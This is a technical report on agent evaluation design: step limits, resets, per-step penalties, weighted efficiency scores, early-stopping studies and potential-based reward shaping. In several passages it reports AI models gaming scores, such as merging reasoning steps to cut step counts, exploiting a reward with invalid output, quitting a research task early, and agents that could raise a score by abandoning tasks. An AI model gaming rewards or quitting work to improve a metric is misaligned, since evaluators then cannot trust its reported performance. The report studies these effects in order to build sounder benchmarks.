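Few agents will recover so completely, but some do start slowly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes StochasticGoose, the agent that won an early competition. In vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen respond and began using them. If people need five actions for an opening level, a cutoff at five times the human count stops the agent after 25 actions.

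The loss can exceed 4% even on the last level. Suppose an agent has earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels. Its game score is 66.7%, because the cap for unfinished games excludes the surplus. If it then finishes level 5 at five times the human count, the level adds only 1.3 points, but finishing also removes the cap, so the game score rises to 78.0%. Stopping the agent just before it finished would leave its score 11.3 points lower.

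Han and colleagues replaced the official limits, which also include 12 hours of running time, with 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.32 to 51.66. The new limit allows fewer actions in total, 50,000 for the 25 games compared with about 85,700 at five times the human reference, but the agent can use them wherever it gets stuck. The 4.3-point gain could also come from the extra time or from chance, since they report repeated runs only for their main evaluations. Raising only the action limit, over several runs, would help show whether it caused the gain.

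The Foundation's claim was probably close to true for the models it tested at launch. They scored below 1%, so most would have had little to gain from continuing. The claim is least likely to hold for agents of middling ability, which get stuck on some levels but can complete others.

An evaluator can control costs without this side effect by setting one limit for the whole game and still scoring each level separately. In the invented game, people need 150 actions in total, so a limit of five times that would be 750. The agent that got stuck on level 2 finishes in 231 actions. It still earns only 4% for that level but keeps its credit for the others. The evaluator can choose the limit by raising it on a sample of tasks until the success rate stops improving. Han and colleagues found little further benefit beyond their limits of 2,000 actions and 48 hours.

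### Stopping an agent that repeats itself

A large step limit is a wasteful way to stop a stuck agent, because the agent has to use every step first. In the 2025 preview, StochasticGoose took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, and brute-force loops made some recordings tens of gigabytes in size. In response, ARC Prize planned to add caps and early exits.

A rule that detects repetition, like the one in the two web agents described earlier, can end such a run much sooner. But it carries the same risk as a cutoff on level 2, because it also prevents whatever the agent would have done next. The GTA1 agent, for instance, recovered from about half of its loops, though in runs that eventually failed.

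The evaluator can measure this risk by letting a sample of flagged runs continue. Suppose 100 flagged runs would each take 30 more steps on average, and 10 would succeed. Stopping them all saves 3,000 steps and loses 10 successes, or 300 steps saved per lost success. If only 2 would succeed, the rule saves 1,500 steps per lost success. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many steps it takes to get a success another way, such as through a fresh attempt.

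A capability test should usually avoid such a rule, or at least report how many runs it ended, because the test software partly causes those failures. If the agent's own product includes the rule, it is part of what the evaluator is testing. A milder version blocks the repeated action and tells the agent, so it can try something else. This also changes the agent's behaviour, so every agent in a comparison needs to run under the same rule.

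No rule against identical actions will catch all brute force. The runner-up in the preview competition, Blind Squirrel, avoided actions that led to loops or left the screen unchanged, but it still took 109,108 actions to complete 13 levels. Evaluators therefore also need an overall step limit.

### Resets, fresh attempts and repairs

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can start over within a run by sending a RESET command. ARC Prize's *Start or reset game instance* states that the command restarts the current level if the player has acted since reaching it, and otherwise restarts the whole game. After a game over, the game accepts only RESET, according to ARC Prize's description of the controls. Under the stricter rules in ARC Prize's *Competition Mode*, a request to reset the game restarts only the level, and the agent gets a single attempt at each game.

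ARC Prize's scoring rules don't say whether RESET itself counts as an action. It changes the game, so by the Foundation's definition it should. But a more important question is whether the count goes back to zero. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level. An agent explores for 60 actions, resets, and then solves the level in 10. These are its possible scores:

| How the evaluator counts | Actions counted | Level score |
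|---|---|---|
| All actions and the reset | 71 | 7.9% |
| All actions but not the reset | 70 | 8.2% |
| Only actions after the reset | 10 | 115% |

Whether the reset itself counts as an action makes almost no difference, but setting the count back to zero would let an agent explore as long as it liked, reset, and then collect full marks for a solution it already knew. Banwait uses the cumulative count, and the paper also refers to the total number of actions on first exposure. Yet some of the human players, after finding a solution, reset the level to improve their efficiency, which could only make their result worse under a cumulative count. They may not have known how the count worked, but an evaluator should check that the human reference and the agent's score count actions across resets in the same way.

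Even with a cumulative count, the score doesn't reflect restarts on levels the agent never finishes, because those levels score zero anyway. An early version of Banwait's agent restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without reaching a goal. The evaluator has to report the number of restarts next to the score to make this waste visible.

ARC-AGI-3 gave its human players only one attempt per game, because a second would partly test memory. Evaluators using other benchmarks may allow several fresh attempts, but they need to report how many. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time has a 78% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, so its best result out of three isn't comparable with another agent's only attempt.

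Faults in the test software are also easy to miss when they affect restarts and endings. In March 2026, ARC Prize fixed one error in how scores updated when a command arrived after a game over, and another that stopped scores from updating when only level resets were allowed. Its release notes also list new versions of 15 public games, released with the revised scoring rule. Evaluators should therefore report the game and scoring software versions with each score, and use a human reference from the same version of the game.

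After a repair, the evaluator should repeat every affected run, including the successes. Repeating only failures inflates the result. If an agent succeeds half the time and the evaluator reruns each failure once on suspicion of a software fault, the agent's measured success rate rises to 75% even though the agent hasn't changed. Whoever decides which runs to repeat should rely on machine and software logs, without knowing whether the agent succeeded.

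### Expected steps per success

If a user can simply try again after a failure, the useful measure is the average number of steps it takes to get one success, including the failed attempts before it. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms call the equivalent measure expected running time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Before the first success there are on average $(1-p)/p$ failures, so the expected number of steps is

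$$E = m_S + \frac{1-p}{p}\,m_F$$

where $m_S$ is the average length of a successful run and $m_F$ is the average length of a failed one. For a set of attempts at the same task, this is the same as dividing the total number of steps by the number of successes. The five invented runs used to compare formulas took 135 steps in total and included three successes, which gives 45 steps per success.

Consider two agents whose successes both take 20 steps. The persistent agent succeeds half the time, but its failures take 50 steps. The impatient agent succeeds 40% of the time, but its failures take only 10:

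$$E_{\text{persistent}} = 20 + 1 \times 50 = 70, \qquad E_{\text{impatient}} = 20 + 1.5 \times 10 = 35$$

If the user gets only one attempt, the persistent agent is better because it is more likely to succeed. If restarts are free, the impatient agent needs half as many steps per success. With a total budget of 50 steps and fixed run lengths, it has time to fail three times and still succeed on its fourth attempt, so its chance of success is 87%. The persistent agent has time for only one attempt, so its chance stays at 50%.

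Restarts usually take some work, since someone has to reset the machine or undo a half-finished form. If each restart counts as $c$ steps, the persistent agent needs $70 + c$ steps and the impatient one $35 + 1.5c$. The impatient agent needs fewer steps as long as a restart counts as less than 70.

The simpler measure in *M-Plan* divides the average length of a successful run by the success rate. It gives the opposite ranking, with 40 steps for the persistent agent and 50 for the impatient one. The measure works only when failed and successful runs have similar lengths, and a strict step limit or an early-stop rule can easily make them different.

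Expected steps per success can also guide the choice of a step limit. Suppose an agent finishes 30% of its attempts at step 10 and another 20% at step 50, and never finishes the rest. With a limit of 50, an attempt takes 38 steps on average and succeeds half the time, which averages 76 steps per success. With a limit of 10, the average is about 33. The shorter limit is better if the user can restart freely, but it lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 30%. The same comparison applies to the earlier example of a repetition rule: if continuing stuck runs takes 300 steps per success and starting fresh takes 76, it makes sense to stop the stuck runs and start again.

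These calculations assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every attempt at the same task, which an overall success rate doesn't establish. The impatient agent's 40% could mean that it always completes four tasks out of ten and never completes the other six. Restarting would then gain nothing, and no number of steps would be enough for the six. The evaluator should therefore run each task several times, calculate the measure for each task, and separately list the tasks the agent never completed.

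The user must also be able to recognise a failure and undo its effects. A coding agent that works on a copy of the files and has a reliable test to pass can start again from a clean copy. But if an agent has paid the wrong supplier, resetting its browser won't get the money back.

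## When a penalty rewards giving up

When a task is easy to restart, an agent that gives up quickly can save its user work. But many evaluations allow only one attempt per task, so a run that ends early fails. A scoring rule encourages an agent to quit too early when the agent still has a worthwhile chance of success but would expect a better score for quitting than for continuing.

### The break-even chance of success

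Suppose a success is worth 1 point, every step costs $c$, and the agent has already taken $k$ steps. If it stops now, it scores $-ck$. If it continues, it has a chance $p$ of succeeding and will take $E$ more steps on average, so its expected score is $p - c(k + E)$. The steps already taken lower both scores equally, so continuing pays only if

$$p > cE$$

With a penalty of 0.01 per step and 30 expected steps, an agent needs a 30% chance of success to break even. An agent with a 25% chance scores better by stopping, although one in four such runs would have succeeded. At 0.05 per step, the break-even chance would be 150%, so the agent should stop even if it is certain to finish in 30 steps.

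The average $E$ includes runs that fail, so it matters how soon the agent finds out whether an approach works. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of success, needs five steps to find out whether the approach works, and needs another 25 steps if it does. The agent then takes an average of 5 + 0.25 × 25 = 11.25 steps. This lowers the break-even chance to about 11%, so continuing gives a higher expected score than giving up. A flat penalty therefore discourages long, uncertain efforts much more than quick checks.

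Partial credit raises the break-even probability of success. If the agent has already earned half the credit, finishing adds only 0.5 points, so taking 30 more steps at a penalty of 0.01 each is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing is above 60%. If the evaluator penalizes only repeated failed actions, $E$ becomes the expected number of repeats, and an agent that keeps trying new actions has no reason to stop.

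Stopping below the break-even can be the right decision. At $0.02 per step and $2 per completed claim, thirty more steps cost $0.60, while a 25% chance of success is worth $0.50, so the user is better off if the agent stops. But if the rate doesn't reflect a real cost, the same decision gives up completed tasks to save steps the user didn't mind paying for.

### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues deliberately favour quick failure in OSWorld-Human. For each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, two computer science students worked out the fewest steps a person would need. The team then scored 16 agents with a Weighted Efficiency Score (WES):

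$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\bar{f}}{L}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $h_i$ and $a_i$ are the human and agent step counts, $\bar{f}$ is the average length of the failed runs, and $L$ is the step limit. The first bracket is the average efficiency, with failures counted as zero. The second is a multiplier that shrinks as failed runs get longer.

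Agents can take tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a couple, and the team uses the multiplier because it expects that "the impracticality of inefficient agents will hamper their usage". That makes sense for a user who is waiting, because they can do the task by hand much sooner if the agent fails after two minutes than if it fails after forty.

But the multiplier can outweigh the successes. Here are two invented agents on ten tasks with a limit of 50 steps:

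| | Persistent agent | Quitting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, each with efficiency 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Failures | 6, all at step 50 | 7, all at step 5 |
| Average efficiency, failures as zero | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.90 |
| WES | 0 | 0.135 |

The persistent agent completes more tasks but scores 0. It would still score 0 if it completed nine tasks perfectly and failed the tenth after using all 50 steps, because the multiplier depends on the average length of failures, not on how many there are. It could then raise its score to 0.39 by deliberately abandoning one of the nine successful tasks after a single step, which would lower the average length of its failures to 25.5 steps.

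An agent's developer can also raise the score by declaring a higher step limit that the agent never uses. Suppose an agent has an average efficiency of 0.20 and gives up on its failed tasks after 25 steps on average. It scores 0.10 with a limit of 50 and 0.15 with a limit of 100, even though its runs are identical. Abhyankar and colleagues say it is fairest to use each agent's own limit, since an agent with a higher limit may take more steps. That holds for agents that use the extra steps, but using the same $L$ for all agents would stop developers from raising scores this way.

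In the published results, some agents completed more tasks than another agent but scored lower. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate computers, completed 23.7% of the tasks and scored 11.0%. InfantAgent completed 35.0% and scored 8.4%, and Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 completed 34.5% and scored 6.6%. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different success rates, reported efficiency and failure length separately. In that version, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 had a higher average efficiency than UI-TARS-72B-DPO (20.0% versus 15.6%), so its longer failures explain its lower score. InfantAgent, at 13.3%, was behind UI-TARS-72B-DPO even before failure length was counted.

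Separate figures are easier to interpret. In the ten-task example, the persistent agent scores 0.20 for efficiency and −0.60 for failures under the earlier method, while the quitting agent scores 0.15 and −0.07. Readers can see that the persistent agent completes slightly more but wastes far more, and decide which difference matters.

### What happens when agents can stop early

*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents lose when they can quit. The study used two Llama 3.1 models and two Mistral models in five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), a grid world (BabyAI), planning games and interactive fiction.

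The agents could stop in two ways. Either the prompt told the agent it could end the run with an EXIT action, or the same model answered a separate question after every step about whether the run should stop. Lu and colleagues also combined the two, so the agent had to confirm any stop the separate check proposed.

The table compares some of the results with those from runs in which the agent couldn't quit. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, gives the penalty per step above which the version that can quit scores higher.

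| Model and environment | How it stops | Success rate | Steps per task | Break-even charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BabyAI | Separate check | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 24B, ScienceWorld | Separate check | 15.6% → 3.3% | 36.9 → 9.5 | 0.0045 |
| Mistral 24B, ALFWorld | Prompt | 58.2% → 31.3% | 25.9 → 17.4 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ALFWorld | Separate check | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 | 0.011 |
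| Mistral 24B, ALFWorld | Separate check | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 | 0.0013 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ALFWorld | Both | 76.1% → 80.6% | 19.0 → 17.0 | Better at any charge |

On BabyAI, the 8B model's success rate fell by 25 percentage points, and it took 20.5 fewer steps per task. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the original version still scores higher, at 0.140 versus 0.095. With a penalty of 0.02, it scores lower, at −0.131 versus 0.029.

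The ScienceWorld result is stronger evidence against a flat penalty. Mistral 24B lost almost four fifths of its successes when it quit early, yet even a penalty of 0.005 per step gives the quitting version the higher score. The original agent succeeded so rarely, and took so many steps in its failed attempts, that a small penalty cancelled the value of its successes.

In other cases, performance fell only slightly or improved. Mistral 24B took about a fifth fewer steps on ALFWorld and completed one fewer task out of 134, a loss of 0.7 points. With both methods combined, Llama 3.1 70B took fewer steps and completed about six more tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the changed prompts may have made its behaviour more varied, but the difference could also be chance.

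Their measure of redundant steps helps separate good stops from bad ones. It counts the steps a failed run takes after reaching its last new subgoal. On BabyAI, stopping early removed only 6.6 redundant steps per task from the 8B model's runs, about a third of the steps it saved. Most of the other saved steps came before a subgoal or from runs that would have succeeded.

Stopping early can also help when another model takes over. Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B quit on ALFWorld and gave the rest of its 40 steps to Llama 3.1 70B. They report that this improved the success rate by more than 10%. Their task-by-task breakdown suggests a smaller gain over letting Mistral 24B continue alone. The handoff solved seven more tasks but failed two that Mistral 24B solved on its own.

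These models are now old, and newer ones can err in the opposite direction. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five newer models on coding tasks, web searches, box-pushing puzzles and a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs without a budget limit, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. They then calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model declared the task impossible.

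| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Success rates fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. False alarms are more common than they appear, because a successful run has to pass a check at every turn and a single false alarm ends it.

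The same models usually recognised failure late. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They also tended to underestimate how much they would need to finish. In the break-even, they overestimate $p$ and underestimate $E$, and both errors favour continuing. If these models tried to follow a flat charge, they would probably stop too late more often than too early. This is an inference, because Lin and colleagues asked for estimates and didn't test behaviour under a charge.

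Recent models sometimes give up far too soon. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max was given a research project and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis but run no experiment, and it said it was ready for the next instruction. No step penalty prompted this, but one would reward it. At 0.01 per turn, the run would score −0.04, while a serious experiment that failed after 50 turns would score −0.50.

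Some developers now build early stopping into the agent's software. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict failure, starting from the first round. The user sets the share of would-be successful runs that the checks must allow to continue. With a target of 90%, an agent that would complete half its tasks without the checks should still complete about 45%. A penalty of 0.01 per step would favour the version with the checks if they saved more than five steps per task.

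*AgentStop* (2026) predicts failure from the model's confidence in the words it generates. Stopping at step 5 cut wasted energy on one question-answering benchmark by more than 20% while reducing task performance by less than 5%. In some settings, stopping even earlier saved less energy.

### Telling the agent, tuning to the rule and reweighting old runs

A penalty can affect an evaluation in three ways. An agent that knows the rule may change its behaviour, developers may build or train agents to suit the rule, or the rule may change how agents rank even if their behaviour stays the same.

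The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* mentions winning but not action counts, so a model that quits a game isn't responding to a stated penalty. Quitting couldn't raise its score either, since unfinished levels score zero.

Telling an agent when to stop may have little effect. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a stopping rule for searches that kept returning useless results. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judged the results useless but mostly kept searching. Only Llama 3.1 8B followed the rule, and only in part. Software that enforced the rule stopped the agents, but it could stop them just before a useful result would have arrived.

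In other cases the wording has too much effect. Lu and colleagues found that a strict version of their separate check easily made Llama 3.1 70B stop, so they gave that model a milder version. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues give an example of models that withheld correct answers after being told not to guess.

If the claim is about how efficiently the agent works, the evaluator should tell the agent how much each step lowers its score, because it can't take into account a penalty it doesn't know about. If the claim is only about ability, the evaluator should leave the penalty out of both the prompt and the score. Running the same tasks with and without the penalty rule in the prompt shows how much the rule changes the agent's behavior.

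Developers can adapt to a scoring rule even if their agent never sees it. In the *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), programs competed to solve the most problems. One entry, Drifters, spent a fixed 100 seconds preparing for each problem. Drifters dropped in the ranking when the organisers rescored the results with a formula that included running time, but the organisers noted that the team wouldn't have used a fixed preparation time under that formula. Rescoring old entries therefore doesn't show how teams would have competed under the new rule.

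The effect can be stronger when developers train on a score. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 50 reward functions for training a model on maths problems. One gave its highest reward for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and the model trained with it got 1,270 of 1,319 answers wrong. The paper attributes this to strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is right. But as described, this function gave bonuses only for correct answers, so that restriction may not be enough to keep training stable.

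Comparing length with an average can also reward giving up if the average includes failed attempts. *Step-GRPO* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, compares each answer's length with the average for other answers to the same question. When that average included wrong answers, short "give-up" responses lowered it and made necessary reasoning look wasteful. An agent benchmark would have the same problem if it based its reference step count on all runs instead of only successful ones.

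Training on a penalty can also work well. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld and deducted 1/40 of the success reward whenever a step returned an observation the agent had already seen. After 100 training steps, 37.0% of its observations in familiar scenes were repeats, compared with 59.3% for a model trained identically without the deduction. The penalized agent also found the object it needed in 87.5% of runs, compared with 76.6%, and succeeded considerably more often.

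This deduction doesn't penalize exploration as long as each step shows the agent something new. Over a 50-step run, the deductions could still add up to more than the reward for success, which would give an agent a reason to quit if it could. But in its failed runs, the fully trained agent kept exploring until it ran out of steps. This result is encouraging for penalizing repeats, but it doesn't show that a flat penalty on every step would be equally harmless.

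The third effect can occur even if no agent or developer responds to the scoring rule. When Abhyankar and colleagues applied their score to runs that other teams had already published, UI-TARS-72B-DPO overtook InfantAgent, though neither agent had changed. An evaluator can undo this kind of distortion by rescoring the same runs. If agents or developers have already adapted to the rule, the evaluator needs new runs, and possibly new agents.

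### Charging only successes, or charging failures the full limit

Either of two changes to the flat penalty removes the reward for quitting. The evaluator can deduct points for steps only in successful runs and give every failure zero, or penalize every failure as if it had run to the step limit.

A penalty doesn't reward giving up if all failures on a task get the same score, $F$, and no success scores below $F$. An agent that gives up gets $F$. If it continues, it gets either $F$ or the score for a success, which is at least as high, so continuing can't lower its expected score, even if its chance of success is tiny.

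With a charge $c$ and a limit of $T$ steps, the scores are:

| Rule | Failure | Success at step $n$ | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge successes only | $0$ | $1 - cn$ | $p(1 - c\bar{n})$ |
| Charge failures the full limit | $-cT$ | $1 - cn$ | $p\,(1 + c(T - \bar{n}))$ |

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average step at which the run would succeed, counted from the start. Since $\bar{n}$ can't exceed $T$, the gain under full-limit charging is never negative. Under successes-only charging, it is never negative as long as $cT$ is at most 1. With a penalty of 0.05 per step and a limit of 50 steps, a success at step 30 would score −0.50, and the agent would do better to quit. Setting a minimum score of zero for successful runs prevents this.

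In the ten-task example from the start of this report, the flat penalty gave an agent with three successes −0.20 and an agent that always quit −0.05. Both remedies reverse that ranking. Applying the penalty only to successes gives the two agents 0.15 and 0, and penalizing every failure for the full limit gives them −0.20 and −0.50.

The BabyAI ranking also changes under a penalty of 0.01 per step that treats every failed run as having used the full step limit. If that limit is 40 steps, as Lu and colleagues give for ALFWorld, the original version of Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than the quitting version even in the least favourable case, where all its successes took 40 steps and all the quitting version's successes took one.

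An agent can benefit from quitting even when every success outscores every failure. *SHAPE* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, guarantees that correct answers outscore incorrect ones, whatever their length. The flat penalty of 0.01 per step with a limit of 50 steps also keeps successes above failures, since the slowest success scores 0.50 and every failure scores below zero. But an agent 30 steps from the end needs a 30% chance of success to make continuing worthwhile. The incentive to quit disappears only when a long failure scores no lower than a short one.

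Competitions between programs that solve logic problems have penalised failures this way for years. They use the penalised average runtime (PAR), which averages the running time over all problems and counts each unsolved one as a fixed multiple of the time limit. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes the version common in SAT competitions, where programs decide whether a logical formula can be true. Any program that runs out of time or "fails to return a result" is scored at twice the limit, so it gains nothing by exiting early. In *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), the limit was 900 seconds and each unsolved formula counted as 1,800 seconds.

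The multiple plays the same role as the charge per step. At 0.01 per step and a limit of 50, a failure costs 50 steps for the limit plus 100 for the lost success, or 150 in all, which is three times the limit. In general, the multiple is

$$1 + \frac{1}{cT}$$

Twice the limit therefore corresponds to a charge of 0.02 when the limit is 50. With a multiple of one, a success is worth only the steps it saves, so this multiple makes most sense as a tie-break. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) lists several competitions that rank programs by the number of problems solved and break ties by average runtime, calculated with this multiple.

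The choice of multiple can change a ranking. Suppose agent A completes 60% of its tasks in 40 steps each, and agent B completes 30% in 5 steps each, with a limit of 50. With a multiple of one, each failure counts as 50 steps, so A averages 44 steps and B wins with 36.5. With a multiple of two, each failure counts as 100 steps, so A wins with an average of 64 to B's 71.5. Neither agent could improve its score by quitting, but the comparison still depends on how much a success is worth.

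Evaluators can test several penalty multiples, as *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) does with one, two and ten. Its three methods ranked the same under each, which isn't surprising because they solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems. The test is more informative when success rates are closer.

All agents also need the same limit. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) calls the multiple arbitrary and warns that a program's penalised runtime can fall when the limit rises. For example, an agent might finish half its tasks at step 10 and need 55 steps for the rest. With a limit of 50 and a multiple of two, its penalised average is 55 steps. With a limit of 60, it finishes every task and the average falls to 32.5, although no run got shorter. If the extra steps don't produce any successes, a higher limit raises the average instead, because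 each failure counts as more steps.

Agents can still game a penalty in other ways when it applies only to successful runs. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) trained a reasoning model with a reward for using few steps and gave no reward for wrong answers. Later in training, the model began merging several steps into one paragraph to lower the count. An agent could similarly lower its step count by bundling several actions into one step.

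The proof also covers only one task at a time. If several tasks share a step budget, an agent may do well to abandon a hard task and use the remaining steps on an easier one. If restarts are free, it may also do well to abandon an attempt and use the remaining steps on a new one.

### Impossible tasks

Both remedies give all failures the same score, so they don't reward an agent for recognising that a task can't be done. Suppose someone has deleted the March claim that the office agent is supposed to submit. One agent discovers this in 5 steps and reports it. Another searches the portal until it reaches the 50-step limit. Both score 0 if the evaluator charges only successes, and both score −0.50 under full-limit charging. The flat charge ranks them correctly, giving the first agent −0.05 and the second −0.50.

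The evaluator can fix this by adding tasks known to be impossible and counting a correct report that the task can't be done as a success. The checker should require the agent to state the reason, such as the missing claim, so that guessing doesn't earn the point.

Even then, the credit can reward weak agents for giving up too early. Suppose an agent estimates a 30% chance that a task is impossible, and it would complete 40% of possible tasks like this one. If the declaration alone earns the credit, declaring the task impossible scores 0.30 on average, while continuing scores 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. Giving up therefore scores higher, even though the task is probably possible. If the evaluator deducts 0.5 for each wrong declaration, giving up scores −0.05 on average, and continuing is clearly better.

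The deduction also protects against an agent that calls every task impossible. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, such an agent scores 0.10 without the deduction and −0.35 with it. When Lin and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to train a small model to estimate its remaining budget, the model either answered "impossible" every time or exploited the reward with invalid output. Training it on example answers before reinforcement learning prevented both failures on the puzzles.

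Their label for an impossible task depends on whether the same agent's run succeeded, so it wouldn't suit a benchmark that gives credit for reporting that a task is impossible. A weak agent that predicts its own failure would be counted as correct, even if another agent could do the task easily. Such a prediction is useful for deciding when to stop paying for a run, but a capability score shouldn't treat it as a success. To give credit for these reports, the evaluator has to establish that no agent could complete the task, for instance by removing something it requires.

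The proportion of impossible tasks also matters. In the warehouse environment, Lin and colleagues made half the goals unreachable, which let them measure missed warnings and false alarms equally well. An ordinary benchmark would need fewer impossible tasks, since an agent that expects half its tasks to be impossible has more reason to give up. Evaluators should also report results on possible and impossible tasks separately, because a single average could hide the fact that an agent does well only on impossible tasks.

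A per-step penalty is much less risky if it applies only to impossible tasks and the agent can't identify them in advance. If the agent estimates a 10% chance that its task is impossible, a penalty of 0.01 points per step lowers its expected score by 0.03 points over 30 more steps, instead of 0.30.

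## What reward-shaping theory permits

Developers who train agents face the same problem as evaluators who score them. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. If the only reward comes from completing the task, an untrained agent may never earn one and so have nothing to learn from. Developers therefore add small rewards and penalties along the way, which is called reward shaping.

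*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged. The result also applies to scoring rules, because a step-level penalty is the same kind of addition.

### Additions that cancel

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, cites a well-known failure in an experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but deducted nothing for riding away from it, so the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

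Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for each move that doesn't reach the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The agent gains 1 point each time it moves forward and back, so with enough time it can earn more by repeating those moves than by reaching the goal.

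The safe additions work differently. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and each move from $s$ to a next state $s'$ adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Evaluation scores normally have no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the addition is simply the change in potential.

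On a three-step run without discounting, the additions are

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the two middle states cancel. If the four potentials are 2, 5, 4 and 0, the additions are +3, −1 and −4, which add up to −2. Any other route between the same two endpoints would give the same total. With discounting, the middle terms also cancel, leaving $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$.

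A loop starts and ends in the same state, so its added rewards sum to zero when there is no discounting. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the bonus was added.

This covers a single run, but an agent often can't be sure what an action will do. Klassen's slides include a short proof for that case. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

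$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and both add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the original equation with the shaped reward in place of $R$ and $Q - \Phi$ in place of $Q$. Shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the best action does not change.

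A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best. This matters for evaluation because few agents act optimally.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Such an addition may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that separately.

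Most penalties for repeated failed actions fall outside the safe form. When the office agent clicks a dead button, the screen doesn't change, so a potential that depends only on the screen can't penalize the click. The evaluator could include the number of repeats in the state and lower the potential by 0.05 for each one. Each repeat would then lower the score by 0.05, but the theory requires the evaluator to add these deductions back at the end of the run.

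### Why final states need a potential of zero

The cancellation leaves only the starting and final potentials. All runs of a task start in the same state, so the starting potential affects them equally. But runs can end in different states, and a difference in their final potentials can change which ending is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. Their rewards are 0 and 100, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10, respectively. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$. The worthless ending has the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes nearly every discount factor anyone would use.

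An earlier proposal was to add no shaping reward on the last move. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the endings can also have different potentials. He instead sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops, so the last move subtracts whatever potential the run has built up. A state where one run stops can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

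Klassen's bicycle example gives the goal a potential of 9 instead of zero. This is harmless because every run ends at that goal and so has the same final potential.

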